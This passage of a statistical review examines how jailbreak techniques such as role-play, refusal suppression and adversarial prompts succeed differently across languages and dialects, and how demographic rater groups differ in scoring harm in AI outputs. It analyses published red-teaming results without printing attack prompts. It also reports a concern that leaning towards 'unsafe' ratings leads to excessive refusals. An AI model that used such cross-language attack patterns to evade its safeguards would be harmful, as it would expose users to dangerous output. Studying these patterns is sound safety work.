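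Ford and colleagues argue that the reversal rules out lenient Mexican raters as the explanation, because general leniency would have lowered every model's rate. This is a good argument against uniform leniency, but the raters changed along with the language, so the Mexican panel could still have judged one model's style of answer more leniently than the American panel did.

The regression has only random intercepts, so a cautious check counts the 18 ratings of each prompt, for a given model and language, as one observation. Pixtral's success rate was 19.3 points above Qwen's in English and 3.6 points below it in Spanish. With this method, the 22.9-point change between languages has a standard error of about 5 points, which puts it well beyond chance, but the 3.6-point gap in Spanish has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The large English gap clearly doesn't carry over to Spanish, where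 the two models may be about equally vulnerable.

### Attack techniques in Spanish

Ford and colleagues mainly claim that attacks relying on wording are weaker in Spanish, while attacks relying on harmful images are stronger. They report that five wording techniques were less effective in Spanish, with ratios from 0.45 for role-play to 0.61 for refusal suppression.

Each odds ratio compares a technique with the baseline, "adding noise", which only 33 prompts used. In English, the odds of success with role-play were 3.2 times those with adding noise. In Spanish, the ratio was 1.46, about 0.45 times the English ratio.

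The published contrasts for each language are enough to recalculate the ratios with "ignore instructions" as the baseline:

| Technique | Prompts | Spanish-to-English ratio, baseline "adding noise" | Spanish-to-English ratio, baseline "ignore instructions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 127 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Ignore instructions | 41 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Response priming | 39 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Strategic framing | 62 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
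| Refusal suppression | 54 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| Adding noise | 33 | 1 | 1.90 |

Relative to the new baseline, the odds for role-play are slightly lower in Spanish than in English, those for three other techniques are slightly higher, and those for adding noise are nearly twice as high. Except for adding noise, the contrasts barely change between the languages. For example, role-play exceeds "ignore instructions" by 2.03 log-odds in English and 1.89 in Spanish.

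The regression therefore gives little support to the claim that Spanish weakens wording attacks in particular. It mainly shows that success rates held up better in Spanish for the 33 noise prompts than for the other prompts, and adding noise is also a way of wording a prompt. The other techniques became less successful as a group, since the overall rate fell by 5.2 points and noise prompts are only 9% of the set. But that is a drop in the overall success rate, which came from Pixtral and GPT-5, and the change of raters may have contributed to it.

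The missing random slopes weaken the evidence further. The published intervals allow a rough joint test of whether all six techniques changed by the same factor between the languages. If language has the same effect on every prompt that uses a given technique, the chi-square is about 52 with 5 degrees of freedom. It falls to about 13 (p = 0.02) if that effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and to about 7 (p = 0.24) if the standard deviation is 1.5. Such variation is conceivable, since the prompts' random intercepts have a standard deviation of 1.74. Without the noise prompts, the test doesn't reject an equal change across techniques even at a standard deviation of 1 (p = 0.46).

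The results are more encouraging for a team that ranks prompts by the technique they use. In English, the techniques from most to least effective are role-play, response priming, strategic framing, refusal suppression, adding noise and "ignore instructions". The Spanish order is the same, except that adding noise ranks above refusal suppression.

The finding about images depends less on the baseline. Prompts that paired a harmful image with a harmless caption (63 prompts) gained a factor of 1.58 in Spanish relative to prompts with text embedded in an image (89 prompts), and about 1.5 relative to prompts that paired harmful text with a harmless image (211 prompts). These gains are only relative. The success rate of all prompts with images fell from 26.7% in English to 22.6% in Spanish, so prompts with harmful images may have lost less than the other kinds.

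Estimates for harm categories also changed between languages. In English, requests about unethical behavior had log-odds 0.07 below those about illegal activities, and in Spanish they were 0.27 above. This shift of 0.34 is larger than the shift for any of the five techniques other than adding noise, but neither the English nor the Spanish difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' reliance on English feedback in training, which they say makes models sensitive to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. The same explanation could predict the opposite, because safety training in English should also teach a model to resist English role-play. Data on one pair of languages can't settle whether the explanation is right.

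### Two jailbreak methods in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* covers more languages but reports rates, not slopes. The researchers tested six models with plain harmful requests and with two kinds of jailbreak, one based on logical expressions and the other on adversarial prompts. Every rate for HarmBench comes from the same 200 requests, which makes it possible to calculate the slopes. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers at these rates:

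| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 4% | 8% |
| Logic-based method | 61% | 63% |
| Adversarial prompts | 15% | 82% |

A method's slope is the log-odds of an unsafe answer with the method minus the log-odds for plain requests. For the logic-based method, the slope is 3.63 in English and 2.97 in Bengali, a difference of −0.65. If the four rates were independent, the standard error of that difference would come from the numbers of unsafe and safe answers behind each rate:

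SE = √(1/122 + 1/78 + 1/8 + 1/192 + 1/126 + 1/74 + 1/16 + 1/184) = 0.49

The estimated difference in slopes is −0.65, with a standard error of 0.49 (z = −1.3), so the data don't show that the slopes differ. For the adversarial prompts, the slopes are 1.44 and 3.96, and their difference of 2.52 has a standard error of 0.52 (z = 4.8).

The rates aren't independent, because the same requests appear in all of them, and this usually makes the true standard error smaller. So the z of 4.8 is probably too low, and there could be a real difference despite the z of −1.3. A proper test needs the result for each request.

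A judge that was simply less accurate in Bengali could not easily explain these results, because it would have distorted the slopes of both methods. To explain the results, the judge's errors would have to depend on the method as well as the language.

The same calculation can test whether the slopes are equal across all ten languages. For the logic-based method, it gives a chi-square of 5.7 with 9 degrees of freedom (p = 0.77). The method raised GPT-4o's unsafe rate in every language, from a range of 3–8% to a range of 44–65%. For the adversarial prompts, the chi-square is 86. They barely changed the unsafe rate in Turkish (6% without them, 5% with them) but raised it to 82% in Bengali. A predictor fitted on English could therefore work reasonably well for the logic-based method but fail badly for the adversarial prompts.

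However, smaller differences in the logic-based method's slope could have gone undetected. With a standard error of 0.49, a comparison of two languages would reliably detect only a fourfold or larger difference in odds ratios.

The logic-based method is also less stable across languages in other models. With Claude Sonnet 4, it left the unsafe rate unchanged at 6% in English but raised it from 6% to 29.5% in Swahili. With Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the rate from 11.5% to 80% in English and lowered it from 47.5% to 19% in Telugu.

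That negative slope in Telugu depends on the requests. On AdvBench, a benchmark with 520 requests, the slope was positive: the same method raised the unsafe rate of the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, in Telugu from 51% to 78%. One possible reason for the difference is that the study counts only unsafe answers and sets invalid ones aside, and a small model may give many invalid answers in Telugu.

On AdvBench too, adversarial prompts affect GPT-4o very differently in English and Bengali, with unsafe rates of 11% and 92.5%. The z for the difference in slopes is only 2.8, despite the larger sample. This is because only one of the 520 plain requests succeeded in English and four in Bengali, which makes any slope measured from plain requests imprecise. Comparing the two jailbreak methods directly avoids this problem and gives a z of about 9 on HarmBench and 20 on AdvBench. The logic-based method is more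 effective than the adversarial prompts in English but less effective in Bengali.

The choice of scale matters here as well. On AdvBench, the logic-based method raises GPT-4o's unsafe rate by 55 percentage points in English and 45 in Bengali. The difference between the two increases has a z of −3.3 when measured in percentage points and −1.6 when measured in log-odds.

Across the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for the logic-based method. On HarmBench, Telugu was among the least safe languages for plain requests but the safest for both jailbreak methods. A team that tested only plain requests would have misjudged which languages are most exposed to attackers.

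### Hazard ratios for AI agents

Talokar and colleagues compared risk in AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Their program tried up to ten attack plans for each harmful task and recorded how many it needed. They report hazard ratios for six languages relative to English. A ratio of 2 means that the next plan is about twice as likely to succeed as in English, if all earlier plans have failed.

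| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

The table gives 95% intervals, and five of the 18 exclude 1. About one would do so by chance if language made no difference. After a Bonferroni correction, only Telugu with Qwen3-Next and Urdu with Gemini 3 Flash still differ from English, in opposite directions. With GPT-5.1, no language clearly differs from English, but the interval for Hindi includes almost a doubling of the hazard, so we can't conclude that Hindi is as safe as English.

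Fewer jailbreaks in a language don't necessarily mean stronger safeguards. Talokar and colleagues read Qwen3-Next's Hindi and Telugu conversations and found that the agent often used the tools but got output that did not achieve the harmful aim.

Their regression gives each harmful task its own baseline hazard and each language a single multiplier, so it assumes that switching to Urdu multiplies every task's hazard by the same factor. If fraud tasks became easier in Urdu and weapons tasks harder, the hazard ratio would average the two effects.

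Their tests of defenses come closer to comparing slopes. A safety instruction reduced Qwen3-Next's score for completing harmful tasks by 33% to 41% in all seven languages. OpenAI's moderation filter reduced the score by 12.5% in English, 17.2% in French and only 2.4% in Telugu. If these figures are reliable, an English test predicts the instruction's benefit in other languages fairly well but greatly overstates the filter's benefit in Telugu.

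### When models and benchmarks matter more than language

The South Asian benchmark by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri can be used to compare variation between languages with variation between models. Success here means only that the model complied with a harmless task. In one experiment, the researchers put English attack wording around tasks in 12 languages and tested 12 models.

In every language, attacks that dictated an output format succeeded more often than attacks that tried to override instructions. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 16 points in Urdu to 27 in Malayalam. Averaged over the languages, it ranged from −10 points for Cohere Command-A to +48 for Grok-4.

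The effect of script also varied by language and model. Writing prompts in Latin letters lowered the average success rate across models by 23 points in Tamil and 43 in Urdu. The drop ranged from almost nothing for Sarvam 1 to 64 points for Gemma 2.

Both sets of figures average over 12 results, so the narrower range between languages isn't due to more averaging. But the wording of the attack families was the same English text for every language, which probably made results more alike across languages. These results provide little evidence about attacks that people write in Hindi or Tamil.

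The performance of a filter built from English examples also varied more between benchmarks than between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) collected 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and flagged any new prompt whose meaning was close to one of them. They tested this filter on four benchmarks in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the area under the curve, or c-statistic.

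| Benchmark | English | Range in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 |

The detector's performance dropped most between English and another language when it fell from 0.993 to 0.847. It fell further between benchmarks in English alone, from 0.993 to 0.615. On JailbreakBench, the detector did slightly better on the translations than on the originals.

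The difference is larger at thresholds that flag at most 1% of safe prompts, where the detector caught 91.9% of unsafe English prompts in safe-guard-prompt-injection and 3.3% in Aegis 2.0. Alanova and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' content, because the first two contain mostly standard attack templates and the others contain a wider range of harmful requests. Comparing languages on only one benchmark would not have revealed the detector's main weakness.

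Language did seem to affect the scores. In a test of codebook size on prompt-injection-safety, the full codebook flagged 98% of unsafe and 80% of safe prompts in English, compared with 70% and 29% in one of the Arabic translations. If all Arabic prompts scored lower, a shared threshold would produce this pattern. A separate threshold for Arabic could correct for that, but it wouldn't help with Aegis 2.0, where the detector barely separates unsafe prompts from safe ones in any language.

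### Varieties of Arabic and Chinese

Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic and usually talk in a regional variety. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, wrote each of 8,270 harmful prompts in the standard language and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. They measured how the success rate changed from standard Arabic to each variety, overall and within 12 harm categories. For each category, they then calculated

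deviation = change in the category − overall change

If a dialect raises the success rate by 2 points overall but by 9 points for privacy, the deviation for privacy is 7 points. This deviation is an interaction between dialect and harm category, measured from the overall increase instead of from the increase in one baseline category.

Measuring from an average would also have made it much clearer which technique behaved differently in Spanish. Relative to the average change of the six attack techniques, role-play has a Spanish-to-English ratio of 0.75, adding noise has a ratio of 1.66, and the other four lie between 0.87 and 1.01.

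Abdelnasser and colleagues found that the order of the models stayed largely the same across varieties. However, a model's result in standard Arabic didn't predict how much its safety would change in dialect, or even in which direction. Some harm categories also became less safe without this showing in the overall figures. With 12 categories and five varieties, each model has 60 deviations, so a few would probably look large by chance even if dialect affected every category equally.

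*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) found low rates of harm in dialectal Arabic. Seven models answered 500 harmful prompts, and a model judge labeled between 0.2% and 4.6% of each model's answers unsafe. But a human annotator disagreed with the judge on 22% of a sample of 242 answers, which is far larger than the differences between the models' unsafe rates. Rates this low would also make slopes hard to estimate, because even the model with the most unsafe answers had only 23 to divide among several dialects and harm categories.

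Testers can also write prompts in Arabic from the start. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 801 such prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, covering eight attack strategies. Human raters found that direct requests and obfuscation were among the most effective strategies. In English tests, direct requests usually succeed less often than jailbreaks, so attack strategy may predict success differently in Arabic. Testing this would require running matched English prompts on the same models, with comparable raters. Abed and colleagues also found that model judges performed poorly compared with the human raters.

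*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) compared Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese with Mandarin and English. Plain requests succeeded at most 8% of the time in every variety, while an automated attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. Dialect alone therefore did little to weaken the safeguards. But with 50 prompts per condition and rates so close to 0% and 100%, the data can't show whether the attack's slope differs between varieties.

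### African American English and stated identity

Much of the research on African American English concerns filters and scoring models. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, cites studies from 2017 and 2019 in which text moderation systems disproportionately flagged African American English as offensive. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, and found that they were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American Language than for White Mainstream English. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) measures whether model judges agree with people and rate toxicity consistently across languages and dialects.

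If a jailbreak predictor uses a toxicity score as a feature, such errors can change the predictor's coefficients. A score that is too high by the same amount for every prompt in a dialect changes only the intercept, whereas errors limited to certain words or topics can change the slopes too. Accuracy and agreement figures for each dialect don't distinguish between these two cases.

Language models can refuse prompts in a dialect less often, whereas filters can block them more often. *Dialect vs Demographics* gave two small open models 2,219 text openings about gender, race, religion and politics. Instructions in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero. When the user stated in standard English that he was Black, the models refused more often. A system that combines a filter with a language model could therefore block more prompts in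 a dialect but refuse fewer of those that pass the filter.

The study collected more than 24,000 responses but used only one instruction for each dialect. Those instructions asked for help and sounded informal, whereas the standard English control did neither, so the result may come partly from the request for help or the casual tone. Estimating how the effect varies between sentences in the same dialect would require several instructions per dialect, with a random effect for each instruction.

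The outcome also differs from jailbreak success, because the text openings came from Wikipedia and answering them isn't necessarily harmful. However, the researchers found that answers to dialect prompts were more negative, especially about politics and religion, so fewer refusals weren't simply an improvement.

*Dialect vs Demographics* builds on an earlier experiment that gave three models a short biography of the user before each question. The models answered less accurately and withheld information more often when the biography described someone who was less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States. Both experiments represent the user with only a sentence or two, so neither shows whether a predictor would hold for prompts that people from these groups wrote themselves.

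### Which studies compare slopes

| Study | Groups | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | US English and Mexican Spanish | Slopes for attack techniques, image types and harm categories |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Standard Arabic and five regional varieties | Changes in success rate by harm category, equivalent to interactions |
| *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* | Ten languages | Rates by jailbreak method, enough to calculate slopes |
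| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 South Asian languages | Rates by attack family and script, with compliance as the outcome |
| Talokar and colleagues | Seven languages | Hazard ratios, which compare levels |
| *Dialect vs Demographics* | Two dialects and three stated identities | Effects of dialect and identity on refusal |
| Alanova and colleagues | Four languages | Detection accuracy by benchmark |
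| Xu | Three Chinese varieties, Mandarin and English | Rates near 0% or 100% |
| *ArabicDialectSafety* | Dialectal Arabic | Unsafe rates by model |
| Mire and colleagues | African American Language and White Mainstream English | Accuracy of reward models |

A search of arXiv in late 2026 for "Chow test" together with jailbreak terms returned ten papers, none of them a safety study that runs the test by name. The search may have missed such a study, and researchers may run an equivalent test of interaction terms without calling it a Chow test. Ford and colleagues have made their ratings and analysis scripts public, so another team could run the joint test on the full data, with a random slope for language for each prompt, and replace the rough chi-square figures for the Spanish techniques with accurate ones.

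## What comparisons across rater groups have found

Appen's American and Mexican panels rated answers in different languages, so a difference between their ratings could come from the language or from the raters. Having every group score the same answers avoids this problem, because only the raters differ.

The most useful feature for comparing rater groups is severity, meaning how harmful experts consider an answer. In a regression of a group's scores on expert severity, the intercept measures how strict the group is toward benign answers, and the slope measures how much its scores rise as expert severity increases. The main question is whether the slope is the same for every group.

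### Severity and race in chatbot ratings

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this question in detail, in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They analyzed judgments by 252 people in the United States and India on 1,340 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters, who answered 16 to 24 safety questions with "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". If a rater answered "unsafe" to any question, their overall rating of the conversation was "unsafe". Experts had graded 656 of the conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

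The researchers fitted Bayesian versions of the ordinal model described earlier, using the normal distribution instead of log-odds. The fullest version lets the effects of severity, gender, age and education differ by race or ethnicity, and includes a random severity slope for each rater.

Between benign and extreme conversations, the chance of an "unsafe" rating rose by 33 percentage points for Indigenous raters (from 20% to 53%) and by 11 for White raters. On the model's own scale, the published coefficients imply a rise of about 0.89 for Indigenous raters and 0.57 for White raters, a ratio of about 1.6, compared with 3 in percentage points. A group that started at 20% and had the White raters' slope would reach 39%, a rise of 19 points. The Indigenous raters' higher starting point therefore accounts for about 8 of the 22 points between the two groups, and their steeper slope for the other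 14.

Even that difference is uncertain, because only ten raters were Indigenous. The 95% interval for their slope runs from barely steeper than the White raters' to about twice as steep. Indigenous raters were also one of seven groups compared with White raters, and their result would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The estimated slopes for South Asian and Latine raters were slightly steeper than for White raters, but both intervals are consistent with no difference.

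The model has no random slope for race within each conversation. Barr's rule requires one, since some conversations may divide racial groups more than others of the same severity. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

A single slope also describes these data poorly. According to the coefficients, ratings rise almost entirely between benign and debatable conversations, for both Indigenous and White raters. Extreme conversations are rated no higher than moderate ones. Indigenous raters seem to separate benign conversations from all the others more sharply than White raters do, but this does not mean they react more strongly to the worst content.

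Groups also differed in how often they answered "unsafe". Younger raters did so more often than older raters. South Asian women answered "unsafe" more often than White raters, and East Asian women did so less often than White raters, although neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect.

### Why a different slope may hardly improve prediction

Homan and colleagues measured fit by the expected log predictive density, which estimates how well a model would predict ratings it hasn't seen (higher is better). Adding the demographic interactions raised it only from −26,514 to −26,510, a tiny gain across tens of thousands of ratings.

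One reason is that the affected group is small. Suppose 4% of raters call extreme answers unsafe 53% of the time, and a model without interactions predicts 39%. The model is 14 points off for this group, but that adds only about half a point to its average error across all raters.

The other reason is that both models already include a severity slope for each rater. If an Indigenous rater reacts strongly to severity, the model estimates this from that person's other ratings, without using their ethnicity. Adding these individual slopes had raised the measure by 39, about ten times as much as the demographic interactions did, which suggests that sensitivity to severity varies much more between individuals than between groups.

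Predicting another rating from a rater in the training data is easier than predicting a new rater's ratings. The model has no individual slope for a new rater, so the group's slope matters more. A team that wants to apply a harm predictor to a new population should measure fit on raters whose ratings were all excluded from training, and report the errors for each group separately.

### Image ratings from 30 groups

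Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited raters much more evenly across demographic groups. For their dataset, DIVE, 637 people rated 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and an AI-generated image. The raters come from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person scored about 50 pairs from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

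When raters scored harm to themselves, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. A woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55. Age made almost no difference overall.

The gaps also depended on the type of harm. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted the images that a panel from one ethnic group would probably call unsafe but a panel of everyone else would call safe. For images tagged as biased, the count was between 24 and 28 for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels. White panels would have missed 17 biased images that other panels flagged. This is evidence of an interaction between ethnicity and harm type, but they didn't test whether scores rise equally with severity across groups.

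### Two measures of responsiveness

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used DIVE to study severity directly. They compared a group's scores with a reference that labels each image safe or unsafe. Their first measure, weighted recall area, is the c-statistic without credit for ties, so an unsafe image counts as correctly ranked only if it scores higher than the safe image it is paired with.

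The second, monotonic precision area, tests whether each step up the scale means more severity. Let P(s) be the share of images with score s that the reference calls unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 4, the measure is

MPA = (1/6) Σₛ Σᵢ [P(s) − highest P(j) for j ≤ i],  s = 1, …, 4 and i = 0, …, s − 1

Dividing by 6 makes the highest possible value 1, and negative totals count as 0. The invented groups below agree about the ends of the scale but not about the middle.

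| | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Second group | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.27 |

In the second group, a score of 3 indicates no more danger than a 1. Neither measure is a regression slope. A Chow test would compare scores given an image's severity, whereas P(s) describes severity given the score. Low values are a reason to suspect that the slopes differ, but they don't estimate by how much.

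The Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision when trained experts supplied the reference labels. Permutation tests, which compare a result with those from randomly shuffled data, gave p-values below 0.05. These groups still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others, but their scores were less consistent in the middle of the scale. Among East Asian raters, P(s) didn't rise steadily between s = 1 and s = 3.

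The researchers then replaced the experts' ratings with the crowd's, excluding the group being tested. This time, the Black groups had the lowest values on both measures, again with p-values below 0.05.

In a repeat of the crowd comparison on 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, monotonic precision was lower among raters who considered religion important and among LGBTQ+ raters. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined.

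### Whose severity scale is the reference

Both analyses of DIVE used the same scores from Black raters. The group that seemed least responsive changed only because the reference changed. Suppose that experts and Black raters both treat racial stereotypes as severe, while most other raters treat them as mild. Black raters would then seem responsive when the experts are the reference and unresponsive when the crowd is. Mishra and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the experts' guidelines cover harms to marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does.

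Experts graded the severity of the conversations, so a slope on severity describes how a group's ratings relate to those experts' grades. Homan and colleagues' finding about Indigenous raters could therefore change with a different panel of experts.

Expert labels aren't a neutral standard either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health safety, found that experts disagreed because they followed different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. Rastogi and colleagues have no demographic data on DIVE's experts, so they can't separate the effects of training and background. A team that compares slopes should use at least two sets of reference labels and report whether the conclusion holds with each.

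### Personal traits and countries

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested slopes for many features at once. They asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters were given a question about the weather as an example of a 0 and one about child trafficking as an example of a 100. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in ratings, while the raters' traits explained 2%, or 7% with interactions among the traits.

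The weight that people gave to particular features also varied with some traits. For instance, the weight of child harm differed by race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation. These interactions were small but significant (p < 0.001). However, that regression has no random effects, so it treats 15,000 ratings from 100 people as independent. The true p-values are probably larger, perhaps much larger.

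International comparisons mostly compare rating levels. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that report both raters' demographics and their geographic background. They used the World Values Survey to group countries into cultural zones, then used likelihood-ratio tests to compare nested regressions.

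Adding zone to models with age, gender and ethnicity improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but it reduced the unexplained variance between raters by only about 5% on average. Letting the effects of demographics vary by zone clearly improved the fit in only one dataset, D3, which covers offensive comments. D3 has 4,300 raters and is the only dataset with age and gender balanced within each zone, so the others may have lacked the statistical power to detect such variation.

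None of these tests shows whether raters in different countries raise their scores equally as severity increases. The regressions for the DICES-990 dataset, whose raters are in the United States and India, include the degree of harm as rated by experts but not its interaction with the rater's country, so they assume the same severity slope in both countries. Adding that interaction, with random severity slopes for raters and random country slopes for conversations, would test this directly.

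### Different use of the scale or different views of harm

Unequal slopes have two main explanations. One group may see the same differences in harm but report them with a narrower range of numbers. Or it may actually consider some harms less serious. Let x be expert severity, h the harm a person perceives and y the score:

h = a + bx and y = c + dh, so y = (c + da) + dbx

Here b reflects the person's view of harm, and d reflects how they use the scale. A regression estimates only the product of b and d, so a slope of 0.6 could come from b = 0.6 and d = 1, or from b = 1 and d = 0.6.

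Separate slopes for different harms help to distinguish the two. A habit of using the scale narrowly should shrink every slope by the same factor, as in the second row of this invented example:

| Group | Slope for violence | Slope for sexual content | Slopes after dividing by the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Narrow use of the scale | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
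| Different view of harm | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.67 and 0.33 |

The last two groups have the same average slope, so a regression that pools the harms can't tell them apart.

Results from DIVE look more like the last row. Against expert labels, Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision of the five ethnic groups for sexual images (0.34, compared with 0.45 for White raters) but the second highest for violent images. A general habit in how a group uses the scale could not easily produce that pattern. Mishra and colleagues give margins of 0.01 for these values, but the true margins are probably several times wider because there were only 250 violent images. Small gaps between groups are therefore weak evidence of real differences.

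Answers to the two harm questions in DIVE also suggest that Black and White raters really disagree about harm. Compared with a White rater, a Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving the higher score for harm to themselves and a 0.53 probability for harm to others. If Black raters simply preferred higher numbers, the gap should be about the same for both questions, so much of the difference seems to concern personal harm.

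Saakyan and colleagues' results fit a mixture of the two explanations. They divided countries into four quadrants by values and looked for items that only one quadrant would probably call unsafe. About 10% of items qualified in most datasets, but only about 3% did under a stricter threshold. On the five-point scales, any score above 0 counted as unsafe, so a group that avoids 0 would flag many items that no other group does.

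In a set of 485 comments from D3, raters from the quadrant with traditional and survival values were the only ones to flag 289, which could reflect general strictness. But raters from the opposite quadrant, with secular and self-expression values, were the only ones to flag another 126. If the quadrants differed only in strictness, the more lenient ones would rarely flag a comment that the strictest one accepts. Some of the 126 may be due to chance, since a quadrant's verdict could rest on as few as three ratings.

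Mishra and colleagues write that low monotonic precision can also come from response habits or from a real mismatch with the reference. In their simulations, moving some scores down the scale barely affected this measure but lowered weighted recall. Giving random scores above 0 to severe items had the opposite effect. Using the two measures together can therefore identify some scoring habits, but not all.

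Careless rating is a third possibility, because someone who clicks at random has a slope of zero. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people suspected of careless rating after checking for unusually high disagreement, repeated identical answers and odd completion times. They inspected each case by hand, but a filter based on disagreement can still remove people with unusual views and make groups look more alike.

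### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to tell whether two groups disagree about harm or use the rating scale differently is to ask people which of two answers is more harmful. A preference for low or middling numbers can't affect that choice. Groups that make the same choices but give different scores use the scale differently, while groups that make different choices disagree about harm. The pairs should mix types of harm, because people may agree about which of two violent images is worse but not about whether violence is worse than a stereotype.

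Shared examples also help. Li and colleagues' two examples fix the ends of the scale, but people can still place a borderline prompt anywhere between them. Adding several examples in the middle would let a team estimate how each person uses the scale, provided that each example seems equally harmful to all groups. The team has to check that assumption with comparisons, because if it is false, correcting for scale use could remove a real difference between groups.

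Raters' explanations can reveal disagreements that their scores don't show. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read 5,372 comments from DIVE's raters. Some raters had reacted to distorted faces or to a mismatch between prompt and image. For an image meant to show a sleeping man covered in red paint, several raters thought that others would see blood. A high score for that image may reflect a different reading of it rather than different values. However, comments were optional, and a third of the raters left none. Requiring a short reason for a random sample of ratings would produce a more representative set of explanations.

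Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements, correcting errors and marking answers that were different but equally right. Before the review, they had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Afterwards, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment.

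### Training one harm-rating model

If groups differ only in how they use the scale, a developer can put everyone's scores on a common scale and train a single model. Adjusting scores for each rater is better than adjusting them for each demographic group, since people within a group also differ. The developer can also train on pairs of answers scored by the same person. Someone who avoids high numbers still gives the worse answer the higher score, so the habit has little effect on the comparison. The resulting model can rank answers, but the developer needs additional data to set a threshold for blocking them.

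Rescaling makes comparisons less accurate if groups disagree about harm. In the table above, it would raise the third group's slope for violence from 1.0 to 1.67, so the group would seem more sensitive to violence than the reference group even though their true slopes are the same. Pooling doesn't solve the problem either. If 90% of raters have a severity slope of 1 and 10% have a slope of 2, a model trained on all of them will learn a slope of about 1.1, which is close to the majority's slope but far below the minority's.

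In that case, the developer could let the model's predictions depend on the rater, or have it predict the distribution of opinions instead of a single score. Li and colleagues found that individual data helped GPT-4.1 predict a person's ratings. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100 when it saw 100 of that person's other ratings, and 25 points when it saw the average ratings of all participants instead. This improvement doesn't show how much of the difference between raters comes from scoring habits and how much from views, because a person's past ratings reflect both.

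Telling a model only which group to imitate works less well. Saakyan and colleagues tested four language models as stand-ins for raters from the four quadrants. For two of the quadrants in D3, the models did no better than a rule that always answers "unsafe". So a developer who wants predictions for a group still needs ratings from its members.

Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting the items on which a group disagrees with the reference, then giving suitable weight in training to those that reflect a distinct view. They also suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group. These recommendations can conflict, because a rater may score as unresponsive just by disagreeing with the reference.

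Saakyan and colleagues warn that when groups disagree about whether an answer is safe, always siding with the group that calls it unsafe could lead to excessive refusals or censorship. They suggest adapting models to the places where people use them.
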